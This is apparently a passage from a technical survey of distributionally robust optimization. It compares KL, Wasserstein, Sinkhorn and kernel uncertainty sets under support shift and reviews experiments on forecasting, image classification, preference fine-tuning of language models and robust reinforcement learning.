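For any Q in the set and its intermediate distribution η, the mean loss under Q is at most the mean of ℓ_λ under η plus λ·C(η,Q). The Donsker-Varadhan inequality bounds the mean of ℓ_λ under η in turn. Adding the two penalties gives at most λr, so

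$$W(r)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\ell_\lambda/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The argument shows only that the right side is an upper bound, but Birrell and Ebrahimi prove equality under mild conditions. The formula is Hu and Hong's with ℓ_λ in place of ℓ.

In the road example with radius 0.3, the best λ is 3 and the worst-case loss is 3.04, compared with 2.86 for KL alone and 2.80 for Wasserstein alone at the same radius. The worst-case distribution uses 0.087 of the radius for reweighting and the remaining 0.213 to move 10.6% of the mass from fog to snow.

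This set contains both the KL set and the transport set of the same radius, so its worst-case loss is infinite whenever the worst-case loss over either of them is. It therefore lacks the advantage that Wasserstein sets have over KL sets when tails are heavy.

Birrell and Ebrahimi designed the method for adversarial training. It also weights each perturbed example, in proportion to exp(ℓ_λ/λ) in the KL case, so training concentrates on the examples most vulnerable to attack. This requires little extra computation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled images, they report improvements of 1.9% and 2.1% against AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. These attacks make small changes to familiar images, so the gains don't show whether the method helps under a new condition such as snow.

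Even when the transport cost of changing a label is infinite, the combined set can include distributions with different label proportions, because reweighting the data requires only a modest KL divergence. It still cannot include a label that the training data lack, such as "stop" on snow.

### What a sample reveals about the combined set

In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) compare two robust problems with the same fixed radius, one centred on the sample and the other on P. They show that, with high probability, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is nearly the same in both, and that a model trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the problem centred on P.

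This guarantee covers distribution shift, whereas those of Lam, Duchi and colleagues, and Gao concern the mean loss under P itself. If the test distribution lies in the set of radius r around P, the trained model's test loss is at most the lowest achievable worst-case loss over that set, plus an error that vanishes as the sample grows. The modeller still has to know that r is large enough for the set to contain the test distribution.

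For KL and suitable ground costs, the error shrinks like √(log N/N) when the model class is not too rich. Birrell and Shen consider ground costs from adversarial training, which are zero for moving an input within a small distance δ and rise smoothly beyond that. They contrast their result with that of Liu and colleagues, who show that the computed worst-case loss is high enough but not that it converges to the worst-case loss around P.

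The theorem covers only classification, with bounded losses that change at a limited rate as the input changes. Every class must also have positive probability, since a rare class may be missing from the sample. For KL, one term of the bound contains a factor of at least e^M/p₀, where M is the largest finite transport cost and p₀ is a number below the probability of the rarest class. With M = 4 and p₀ = 0.1, the factor is at least about 546, and the number of samples needed grows with its square. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short moves, as in adversarial training, and weak for moves long enough to reach a new kind of road.

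### Weight as an extra coordinate

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) treats reweighting as a form of transport. Each training point gets a second coordinate, a weight w, which starts at 1. A transport plan can change the point's position v, its weight, or both, and a single ground cost measures the whole change. The weights must average 1 so that the result is still a probability distribution, and the objective is the mean of the weighted loss ℓ(v)·w.

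The familiar sets correspond to particular prices:

- If changing the position has infinite cost and a weight w costs φ(w), the plan can only reweight, which gives a φ-divergence set.
- If changing the weight has infinite cost, the plan can only move points, which gives a Wasserstein set.
- If a weight w costs φ(w) and moving the weighted point over a distance d costs a further w·d, the plan can do both.

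The third choice leads to the divergence of Birrell and Ebrahimi, because moving a point of weight w means moving w units of mass. They confirm that, with this choice and under suitable assumptions, both approaches reduce to the same finite problem. In general, neither framework contains the other.

Divergences with a finite growth constant need an extra point, because reweighting can only change the weights of points already included. Blanchet and colleagues add a placeholder with zero weight at the point with the highest loss, and the transport plan can then raise that weight. Such divergences therefore depend on which points the modeller lists as possible.

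A stricter version of the constraint requires the weights to average 1 separately for each training point. Dry and foggy drives then each keep their original share of the probability mass, and the weights affect only how that share is distributed. Under the looser constraint, foggy drives can gain mass while dry ones lose it.

The formulation yields a worst-case value and a plan showing how each training point is moved and reweighted to reach it. A modeller can check, for example, whether it is plausible for a foggy drive to become a snowy one and double in weight. But the framework gives no guidance on how heavily to penalise moving or reweighting points. It lets a modeller express many assumptions about the future in a common form, and all of them must come from outside the training data.

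### Sinkhorn sets and the reference measure

Wasserstein worst cases concentrate on a few points, and finding those points can be hard. Wang, Gao and Xie avoid both problems in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* by charging a transport plan for being concentrated. The Sinkhorn distance of Q from P is

$$\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_\gamma\Big[c(Z_0,Z)+\kappa\log\frac{d\gamma(Z_0,Z)}{dP(Z_0)\,dR(Z)}\Big],$$

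where γ is a plan that carries P to Q, κ is a positive number and R is a reference measure that the modeller chooses. The measure R need not be a probability distribution. Sul, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge*, use ordinary volume, which treats all regions of equal size alike.

The logarithm is a KL-type term, so it again requires absolute continuity, but with respect to R instead of P. If Q gives positive probability to an event that has zero measure under R, the distance is infinite. The modeller chooses R and so decides which unseen points Q can give probability to.

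A Sinkhorn set is built from a KL set around a blurred version of the training data. To see this, let K be the random blur that sends a training point z₀ to z with density proportional to exp(−c(z₀,z)/κ) with respect to R. The quantity inside the infimum in the definition then equals κ times the KL divergence of the plan γ from the plan that draws a training point and blurs it with K, plus a constant that does not depend on γ.

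Suppose the four roads have equal weight in R, the ground cost is distance, and κ is 1. The blur turns a foggy road into a snowy one with probability 8.3%, and the worst case can raise that figure within a finite radius. If snow has a hundredth of the weight of each other road, the probability falls to 0.09%. If R gives snow no weight, as when the modeller uses the training distribution as R, the set excludes snow at every radius. Distance also matters. If R includes a flooded road at equal weight, the blur turns a foggy road into a flooded one with a probability of only about 10⁻²¹.

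When volume is the reference, a Sinkhorn set around a sample does not contain the sample's own empirical distribution, because a finite set of points has zero volume. It also excludes the distribution of readings from a sensor that sometimes sticks at one value. For images, volume gives the same weight to a street scene as to an array of random pixels, so a reference that gives more weight to plausible images would be a more useful assumption. Some methods learn such a distribution from data for the same reason.

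In the dual formula, the logarithm of an average replaces the search for the worst destination:

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\kappa\,\mathbb E_{P}\Big[\log\int e^{(\ell(z)-\lambda c(Z_0,z))/(\lambda\kappa)}\,dR(z)\Big]\Big\}.$$

As κ goes to zero, the largest term dominates the integral, which recovers the Wasserstein dual for a reference such as volume. For positive κ, a modeller can estimate the integral by sampling. Sul and colleagues also replace the loss around each training point with a linear approximation. If the transport cost is squared distance, the worst-case destinations then follow a Gaussian with variance κ/2 in each direction, centred on the training point shifted along the gradient of the loss. Sampling from this Gaussian requires no optimisation. But the linear approximation is accurate only near the training point, so it may miss a distant region where the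 loss rises sharply.

### Kernel distances

Sets based on a kernel handle moves and changes of weight with one distance and no intermediate distribution. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two points. The resulting distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)^2=\mathbb E[k(X,X')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)]+\mathbb E[k(Y,Y')],$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. Liu and colleagues cite Staib and Jegelka (2019) for DRO with this distance, and Zhu and co-authors (2021) for DRO with a broader family of distances to which it belongs.

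The maximum mean discrepancy with a bounded kernel is finite for every pair of distributions, so it doesn't require test data to lie within the training support. For example, with the kernel exp(−(x−y)²/2), the distance stays finite when a tenth of the mass at each training point moves to a single new point.

| Destination | Position | Total variation | Wasserstein | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
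| Sleet | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.091 |
| Snow | 4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.127 |
| Floods | 50 | 0.1 | 4.93 | 0.129 |

The kernel distance places sleet near fog but barely distinguishes snow from floods. Once two points are several units apart, their similarity is practically zero, so moving them farther apart has practically no effect. At long range the set behaves like a total variation set, so if the loss is unbounded above, its worst case is also infinite at every positive radius. A wider kernel extends the useful range but makes nearby points harder to distinguish.

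The kernel distance is attractive for statistical reasons. With k(x, x) = 1, the mean squared distance between a distribution and a sample of size N from it is at most 1/N in any dimension. A radius of a few times 1/√N is therefore enough for the set to contain P, even for continuous data, whereas the radius a Wasserstein set needs can shrink more slowly as N grows. Unlabelled test inputs can also be used to estimate how far the input distribution has moved, with an error of the same order.

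A small kernel distance limits the change in loss only if the loss suits the kernel. Each kernel defines a space of smooth functions with a norm that measures how rough they are. If f is such a function and a constant f₀ makes f₀ + f at least as large as the loss at every possible point, then every Q in the set satisfies

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ f_0+\mathbb E_P[f]+r\,\|f\|.$$

A modeller can minimise the right side over f₀ and f. But the condition covers every possible point, including snow, so checking it requires knowing the loss there or assuming a limit on it. If the loss jumps where snow begins, f must be rough and have a large norm, which weakens the bound.

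### Are two budgets harder to set than one?

Combining the two kinds of set adds a second radius, when practitioners already struggle to choose one. Searching over both takes more computation, and held-out training data are no more useful for choosing two radii than for choosing one. Mistakes in the two radii can also compound. If the set moves points before reweighting them and the KL budget is 0.1, raising the transport budget from 0.15 to 0.3 raises the worst-case loss on the roads from 3.59 to 4.34. With a Wasserstein set alone, the same change raises it only from 2.35 to 2.80.

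Merging the budgets still leaves the modeller a second choice, because the ground cost sets the exchange rate between reweighting points and moving them. The divergence of Birrell and Ebrahimi adds a unitless KL term to a transport cost that has units. If the modeller measures road positions in units twice as long, every distance halves, and the worst-case loss at radius 0.3 rises from 3.04 to 3.81, although the roads have not changed. Halving the radius would cancel the change of units in a pure Wasserstein set, but here it would also halve the budget available for reweighting. For their own order of the steps, Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss under a single combined budget is the largest of the two-budget values over all ways of splitting it, so a modeller who sets one radius does not control the split.

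The other sets also have more than one parameter. Sinkhorn sets need κ and a reference measure, and sets based on kernel distances need a kernel width. Even a plain Wasserstein set depends on a ground cost. A KL set has one parameter only because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that puts probability on an unseen point.

With separate budgets, a modeller can sometimes base each on a different kind of evidence. Past seasons show how much the mix of dry, wet and foggy roads varies. If the worst recorded season was the "foggier" distribution, a KL radius of 0.24 covers it. The modeller can estimate a transport budget from the tolerance of a sensor, or from the difference between an old camera and its replacement. When reweighting comes first, the two budgets keep their separate meanings, and in the road example their effects add up. The case for two budgets is weaker when the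 modeller has evidence for neither, or when the moving step comes first and a small error in one budget multiplies the effect of the other.

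## Experiments on shifted data and in reinforcement learning

After a support shift, the worst-case loss over a KL set no longer bounds the test loss, but a model trained with the set may still perform well. KL training gives more weight to the hardest examples, and a model that performs well in dense fog may also perform better in snow, although the objective does not ensure this. Experiments are needed to measure how much the missing guarantee affects performance in practice.

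Older work on shifted data often used group DRO, introduced in 2020, which takes the worst case over the proportions of known groups. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, point out that group DRO keeps the distribution within each group fixed. Because it only reweights the groups, good results with it are little evidence of how well a model handles points outside the training support. More recent experiments compare KL and Wasserstein sets directly.

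### An uncertainty set made of generative models

Wen and Yang built GAS-DRO to allow for support shift without searching over every possible distribution. Each distribution in their uncertainty set is the output of a generative model, usually a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a data point remains. To train one, a modeller adds noise to real examples and teaches a network to predict that noise. The reconstruction loss is a weighted average of the squared prediction errors.

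Let Q_G be the distribution that a generator G produces, and J(G) its reconstruction loss on the training data. GAS-DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb E_{Q_G}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(G)\le\varepsilon.$$

The constraint limits the reversed KL. Writing p and q_G for the densities of P and Q_G, we have

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_G)=\mathbb E_P[\log p(Z)]-\mathbb E_P[\log q_G(Z)]\ \le\ J(G)+C.$$

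The first average does not depend on the generator. The second is the average log-likelihood of the training data under the generator, and the reconstruction loss limits how low it can fall. A generator in the set must therefore assign the training data a high likelihood, but it may also produce data absent from the training set. The constant C depends on the entropy of P, though not on the generator's parameters, so ε is not itself the radius of a reversed-KL set.

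The likelihood also avoids a problem with finite samples. The reversed KL from a sample to a continuous distribution is infinite, but a modeller can still compute the reconstruction loss on the sample.

The set contains only distributions that the chosen network can produce, so it is smaller than a full reversed-KL set. For an unbounded squared error, the worst case over the full set would be infinite. Wen and Yang rule this out in their convergence proof by assuming an upper limit on the loss. They also show that a generator that cannot produce the true worst-case distribution adds an error of at most LΓ. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and Γ is the largest Wasserstein distance from a possible test distribution to the nearest one that the generator can produce.

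Training alternates between the generator and the model. The generator maximises the mean loss minus μJ(G), where the multiplier μ rises when the reconstruction loss exceeds ε and falls otherwise. Wen and Yang treat this maximisation as a reinforcement learning problem, in which denoising paths that end in high-loss data become more likely. To save time, they adjust only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps. The generator then produces a new data set, and the model trains on it.

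### Electricity data from other regions

Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A small recurrent network takes a window of hourly values and predicts the next one. They trained it on 438 sequences from a California grid in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets, of 312 sequences each, came from the same grid in 2021 and 2022, and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom in each year from 2021 to 2024.

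| Method | Average squared error | Highest error on any test set | Average after masking 30% of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 0.0174 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 0.0278 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | not tested |
| Diffusion data, no DRO | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 0.0319 |
| KL | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 0.0425 |
| Wasserstein | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 0.0699 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 0.0782 |

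(DRAGEN uses a Wasserstein ball in the space of codes that an autoencoder learns. P-DRO uses a diffusion model to search a KL set.)

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on all 14 test sets, and its average error was 64% lower than that of ordinary training. Part of this gain comes from the extra data. Adding diffusion-generated sequences to ordinary training, without the worst-case search, reduced the average error to 0.0271, slightly below the 0.0288 of KL training. The worst-case search reduced it by a further 40%.

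P-DRO is the most useful comparison for the effect of the uncertainty set, because it used the same diffusion architecture as GAS-DRO but a KL set. Its average error was 0.0259, against 0.0163 for GAS-DRO. This agrees with the theory that a KL set leaves out distributions that matter, although P-DRO also relies on approximations that Wen and Yang consider crude.

Training took much longer with the diffusion model, at 1,897 seconds compared with 149 for KL and 143 for ordinary training. Replacing the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each example into a short code and reconstructs it, cut the time to 494 seconds and gave nearly the same average error, 0.0168.

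The average error was lowest with a budget ε of about 0.015. Smaller values kept the generator too close to the California data, and larger ones trained the forecaster to handle sequences unlike any in the test regions.

### Why KL training did better than Wasserstein training

On the electricity data, KL training had a lower error than Wasserstein training on 12 of the 14 test sets. The two exceptions, California in 2022 and the United Kingdom in 2024, had the smallest Wasserstein distances from the training data. KL's advantage was largest on the two most distant sets, Queensland in 2021 and 2022, where the error under Wasserstein training was about 50% higher. This pattern contradicts the expectation that KL training fails as test data move further from the training data.

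One possible explanation is that the supports overlap. A windless week in Texas may produce much the same sequence as one in California. If so, the shift is mostly a change in how often each pattern occurs. The Wasserstein distances that Wen and Yang report do not show whether the supports overlap, because reweighting alone can also produce a large distance.

But overlap cannot explain the results for corrupted data. In one test, Wen and Yang replaced 30% of the values in each sequence with the constant 1. Real carbon intensity varies from hour to hour, so a sequence with so many identical values should have essentially no probability under the training distribution. KL training still had the lower error on all 14 masked test sets, with an average of 0.0425 against 0.0699.

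The Wasserstein solver is a more likely cause. Wen and Yang used an approximate method that perturbs the training examples by gradient steps within a norm limit and trains on the results. They suggest it performed poorly because this search can stop at a mild perturbation near the original example or reach an extreme one that no power grid would produce. It was also the slowest method, at 2,896 seconds.

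DRAGEN's results support this reading. It is also a Wasserstein method, but it measures distance between learned codes instead of raw sequences, so a short move is more likely to lead to another realistic sequence. It had lower error than KL training on all 14 test sets. DRAGEN also benefits from a generative model, which confounds the comparison, but the results still show that the ranking of KL above Wasserstein depends on the ground cost and the solver.

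Tuning may also have affected the results. For each method, Wen and Yang chose the budget with the best average result on several validation sets and used it for all 14 test sets. A Wasserstein radius that suits a nearby region may be too small for a distant one, and the best compromise depends on which shifts the validation sets contain. Some of the differences are also tiny. For the United Kingdom in 2024, the errors were 0.0176 and 0.0178.

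KL training still improved on ordinary training by 36%, even though its uncertainty set can contain only reweighted California sequences. The likely reason is that the forecaster is a small network that cannot fit each sequence separately. Making it fit the hardest California sequences also changes its predictions elsewhere, and in this experiment the change helped. The protection comes from the model class rather than the KL set, as it did with the straight-line model of stopping distance.

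### Handwritten digits and server workloads

Wen and Yang also ran an image experiment, in which the order reversed. They trained a classifier with only eight hidden neurons on 4,096 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They tested it on MNIST and on USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, each in its original form and with three kinds of corruption. Average accuracy over the eight test sets was 71.5% for GAS-DRO, 67.1% for Wasserstein, 65.3% for KL and 62.0% for ordinary training.

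Wasserstein training was more accurate than KL training on seven of the eight test sets. The exception was the original MNIST test set, the only one without a shift, where KL training had the highest accuracy of all the methods, at 86.9%.

Some of these tests almost certainly use data outside the training support. Clean MNIST images have a uniformly black background, and Gaussian noise changes nearly every pixel, so a noisy image has practically no probability under the clean distribution. On noisy MNIST, accuracy was 74.2% with Wasserstein and 70.3% with KL. A Wasserstein set with a pixel-based ground cost is also best suited to covering small changes to many pixels. A different electricity market is not a small perturbation of each training sequence, which may be why the same solver did worse there.

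The pattern in the electricity results also appears in *3D-Learning*, a second study by the same group. Wen and colleagues predicted the workload of servers that run language models, so that an operator could reserve enough capacity in advance. They trained on 751 sequences from a conversation service in 2023 and tested on seven sets from conversation and coding services in 2023 and 2024. They measured regret, the share of the best achievable net benefit that the operator loses through wrong predictions.

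| Test set | KL | Wasserstein | No DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations 2023 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.130 |
| Conversations 2024 | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Code 2023 | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.399 |
| Code 2024 | 0.456 | 0.627 | 0.610 |
| Average of all seven | 0.261 | 0.335 | 0.363 |

(The other three test sets are half-and-half mixtures of these data, so they add little independent evidence.)

KL had the lower regret on six of the seven sets, and the exception was again the set closest to the training data. For code in 2024, Wasserstein training did slightly worse than training with no uncertainty set. Adding noisy copies of the training data gave an average regret of 0.277 or 0.292, depending on the noise, also below the Wasserstein figure. But Wen and colleagues used the same approximate Wasserstein solver as in the electricity study, so both results share the solver's weaknesses and do not independently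 confirm each other.

The KL radius was 2, so the uncertainty set includes a distribution that puts all its weight on the hardest e⁻², or 13.5%, of the training sequences. This is far more reweighting than sampling error would justify, but it still adds no new sequences. The diffusion-based method, which can add sequences, had an average regret of 0.164.

### Preference data for language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a scoring model has marked one response as better. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how much the model has raised the odds of the preferred response over the other, compared with a fixed reference model. The data shift when later users have different tastes or ask about different things.

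In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) built two robust versions of direct preference optimisation, one using a KL set and the other a Wasserstein set. The KL version weights each preference pair in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the pair's loss and the temperature τ replaces the radius. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. This penalty is an approximation based on Gao's theory, and it holds when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Because it relies on this approximation, the Wasserstein version never computes the loss on unseen prompts, even though a Wasserstein set contains them.

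In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on artificial preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO performed worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions remained stable.

But this shift stays within the training support. Xu and colleagues generated the preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a positive probability of winning, however low its score, so changing the scores never makes a probability zero. For example, if a response wins 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test, the KL divergence for that pair is about 1.76. A large enough KL set around the true training distribution therefore contains the shifted preferences, and the theory predicts the good result for KL.

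The largest experiment used a public leaderboard of six language tasks. Each training pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses to a prompt, chosen by a scoring model.

| Model and method | Following instructions | Hard mathematics | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 3 billion, KL | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
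| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 8 billion, KL (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

(Xu and colleagues did not run the Wasserstein version at 8 billion parameters because of the computing cost.)

The leaderboard prompts differ from the training prompts, so these tests probably go outside the training support. But the leaderboard measures whether answers are correct, while both uncertainty sets are used to compute a worst-case preference loss. Neither worst-case value would therefore bound the leaderboard result, even if the sets contained the leaderboard prompts.

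The gains may also be due more to a weak baseline than to robustness. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO for a single epoch, using preferences from the same scoring model. It scored 0.754 on instructions and 0.195 on hard mathematics, close to the KL version's scores in Xu and colleagues' study. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the similar scores suggest that much of the KL gain came from avoiding damage that ordinary DPO did in Xu and colleagues' runs.

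In their own experiments, Jian and Yang replace words in the prompts with synonyms, a shift that more plausibly moves the data outside the training support. They compare the Wasserstein version with ordinary DPO on two small models, but do not include the KL version.

| Base model | Method | No shift | Synonyms | Synonyms, new group proportions and new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | DPO | 86.9% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
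| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Wasserstein | 84.9% | 85.1% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | DPO | 88.8% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Wasserstein | 87.5% | 87.8% | 86.7% |

On the first model, the Wasserstein version loses two points of accuracy without a shift and gains about two with a shift. On the second, it loses a point without a shift and gains nothing with a shift. Whether an uncertainty set that allows new prompts helps therefore depends on the model as well as the shift.

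Jian and Yang's method, TPO, treats the preference label separately, and this part shows clearly what an unseen point can do to an objective. A data set records each pair with one label, so the opposite label for that pair has zero probability in the sample. A KL set can change the weight of the pair but can never reverse its label. TPO allows a share ρ of the label's probability to flip. A flipped label has a loss of log(1 + e^m), which exceeds the original loss by exactly m. For a positive margin, the worst-case loss is therefore

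$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\,m.$$

Without the second term, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence in every recorded preference. With it, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 when ρ is 0.05. Reweighting cannot produce this limit, because a larger margin still lowers the loss on every recorded pair, whatever its weight.

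On the smaller Qwen model, the full method reached 85.5% with synonyms and 85.3% with all three shifts combined, both higher than the plain Wasserstein version. The full method still assigns infinite transport cost to any change in the responses, so its uncertainty set excludes new kinds of response.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead uses a total variation set around the prompt distribution. This set allows distributions that include unseen prompts, unless an implementation restricts it to the recorded ones. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that in Wasserstein versions, the transport cost between two texts may not reflect how similar people find them.

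### Next states that never occurred in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by repeatedly observing a state, choosing an action, receiving a reward and moving to a next state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. An agent trained in a simulator may face different transition probabilities in the real world.

Robust reinforcement learning places an uncertainty set around these probabilities, usually a separate one for each state and action. If V(s′) is the total reward that the agent can expect from state s′ onwards in the worst case, the value of taking action a in state s is

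$$R(s,a)+\inf_{Q\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim Q}[V(s')],$$

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The agent wants high rewards, so the worst case is now a minimum.

With a KL set, a next state that has zero probability in the simulator has zero probability in every transition model in the set. This applies at every step, so if the simulator never leads from a dry, wet or foggy road to a snowy one, no sequence of worst-case transitions starting on those roads reaches snow. Robust training therefore gives the agent no incentive to learn to drive on snow, however large the radius.

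Total variation sets include distributions in which it snows, and Wasserstein sets do too if the radius is large enough. But the agent then needs to know the value of snowy states, which it never visits in the simulator. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this the curse of support shift in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. They prove that, with total variation sets, no algorithm that learns only by interacting with the training environment can be efficient in general.

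In a small example, each episode starts on an ordinary road and lasts one transition. In training, the road always stays ordinary, and the agent earns a reward of 1. On snow, braking would earn 0.5 and steering 0 in world A, and these rewards would be swapped in world B.

With a total variation radius of ρ, the worst case moves a probability of ρ to snow. An agent that would choose the better action on snow has a robust value of 1 − 0.5ρ, and one that would choose the other action has 1 − ρ, a shortfall of 0.5ρ per episode. The two worlds produce identical training data, so the agent behaves the same way in both. Whatever it would do on snow, its shortfalls in the two worlds add up to 0.5ρ per episode. Over K episodes, the total shortfall, called regret, is therefore at least 0.25ρK in one of the worlds.

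At ρ = 0.1 the regret is 250 after 10,000 episodes and 2,500 after 100,000, so the average shortfall per episode never improves. With an efficient algorithm, regret would grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and the average shortfall would tend to zero. If a wrong choice on snow also reduces the agent's reward for the rest of a longer episode, the regret grows with the length of the episode too.

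A KL agent has no regret in this example only because its uncertainty set leaves out snow, the state that makes learning hard. Without snow, both policies have a robust value of 1, so there is nothing to learn.

The total variation agent could avoid the problem if it could start the simulator on a snowy road and practise there. But the simulator would have to represent snow correctly, which requires additional knowledge about the unseen state. The impossibility result applies when the agent can reach states only through the training transitions.

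### Rare next states and KL sets

Including a little snow in training makes the KL problem meaningful again, but much of the difficulty returns because the agent rarely sees any. Suppose the simulator produces snow once in a thousand episodes and the KL radius is 0.1. The set then allows a snow probability of up to about 3.7%. If snow appears only once in a million episodes, the set still allows about 1.2%. Snow's effect on the robust value falls to about a third, while the agent must wait a thousand times longer to see any.

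This mismatch fits the arbitrarily slow convergence of KL-based estimates in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

Long episodes make the mismatch worse. Suppose an accident requires ten unlucky transitions in a row, each with a training probability of 10%. At radius 0.1, the KL set allows each transition a probability of up to about 25.7%. This multiplies the probability by 2.57 at every step, so the accident is about 12,600 times as likely in the worst case as in training. All the states lie inside the training support, yet the full sequence occurs only once in ten billion training episodes on average.

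### Assuming that the worst state is worth nothing

For total variation sets, Lu and colleagues find that learning by interaction is possible when the lowest robust value across all states is zero. They call this condition the vanishing minimal value assumption.

The formula for the total variation worst case shows why this helps. For values instead of losses, it becomes

$$\inf_{Q:\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[V]=\rho\,\min_{s'}V(s')+(1-\rho)\,A_{1-\rho},$$

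where A_(1−ρ) is the average of the lowest values that cover a share 1 − ρ of the training probability. The second term involves only next states that occur in training, so the agent can estimate it from experience. The first is the contribution of the worst possible state, which the agent may never have seen. If the lowest value is known to be zero, the first term disappears.

Suppose the next state in training is worth 10, 8 or 5 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its mean value is 8.4. At ρ = 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst possible state. If that state is worth zero, the robust value is 0.4·10 + 0.3·8 + 0.2·5 + 0.1·0 = 7.4, and the agent can calculate this value without ever visiting it.

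The average A_(1−ρ) is also the worst case over reweightings that raise no probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). Under the assumption, the total variation problem is therefore equivalent to a reweighting problem with future rewards multiplied by 1 − ρ, so the calculation no longer has to account for support shift. Lu and colleagues use this equivalence to design an algorithm that is guaranteed to learn efficiently by interaction. They believe it is the first algorithm for robust reinforcement learning with such a guarantee.

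The assumption is natural when some state ends all further reward, such as a crash that destroys the vehicle, and no reward is negative. It fails in the two-action example, where the lowest state value is 0.5, which the best choice on snow earns.

Adding a crash state worth zero to that example would satisfy the assumption and remove the regret. In the worst case, probability would move to the crash state, so the choice between braking and steering would no longer affect the robust value. The agent's guarantee of at least 1 − ρ would hold for any test world within the radius, including one where a share ρ of the roads are snowy. But the agent would still not have learned whether to brake or steer on snow. It can learn efficiently because the worst case is so bad that driving better on snow could not improve it.
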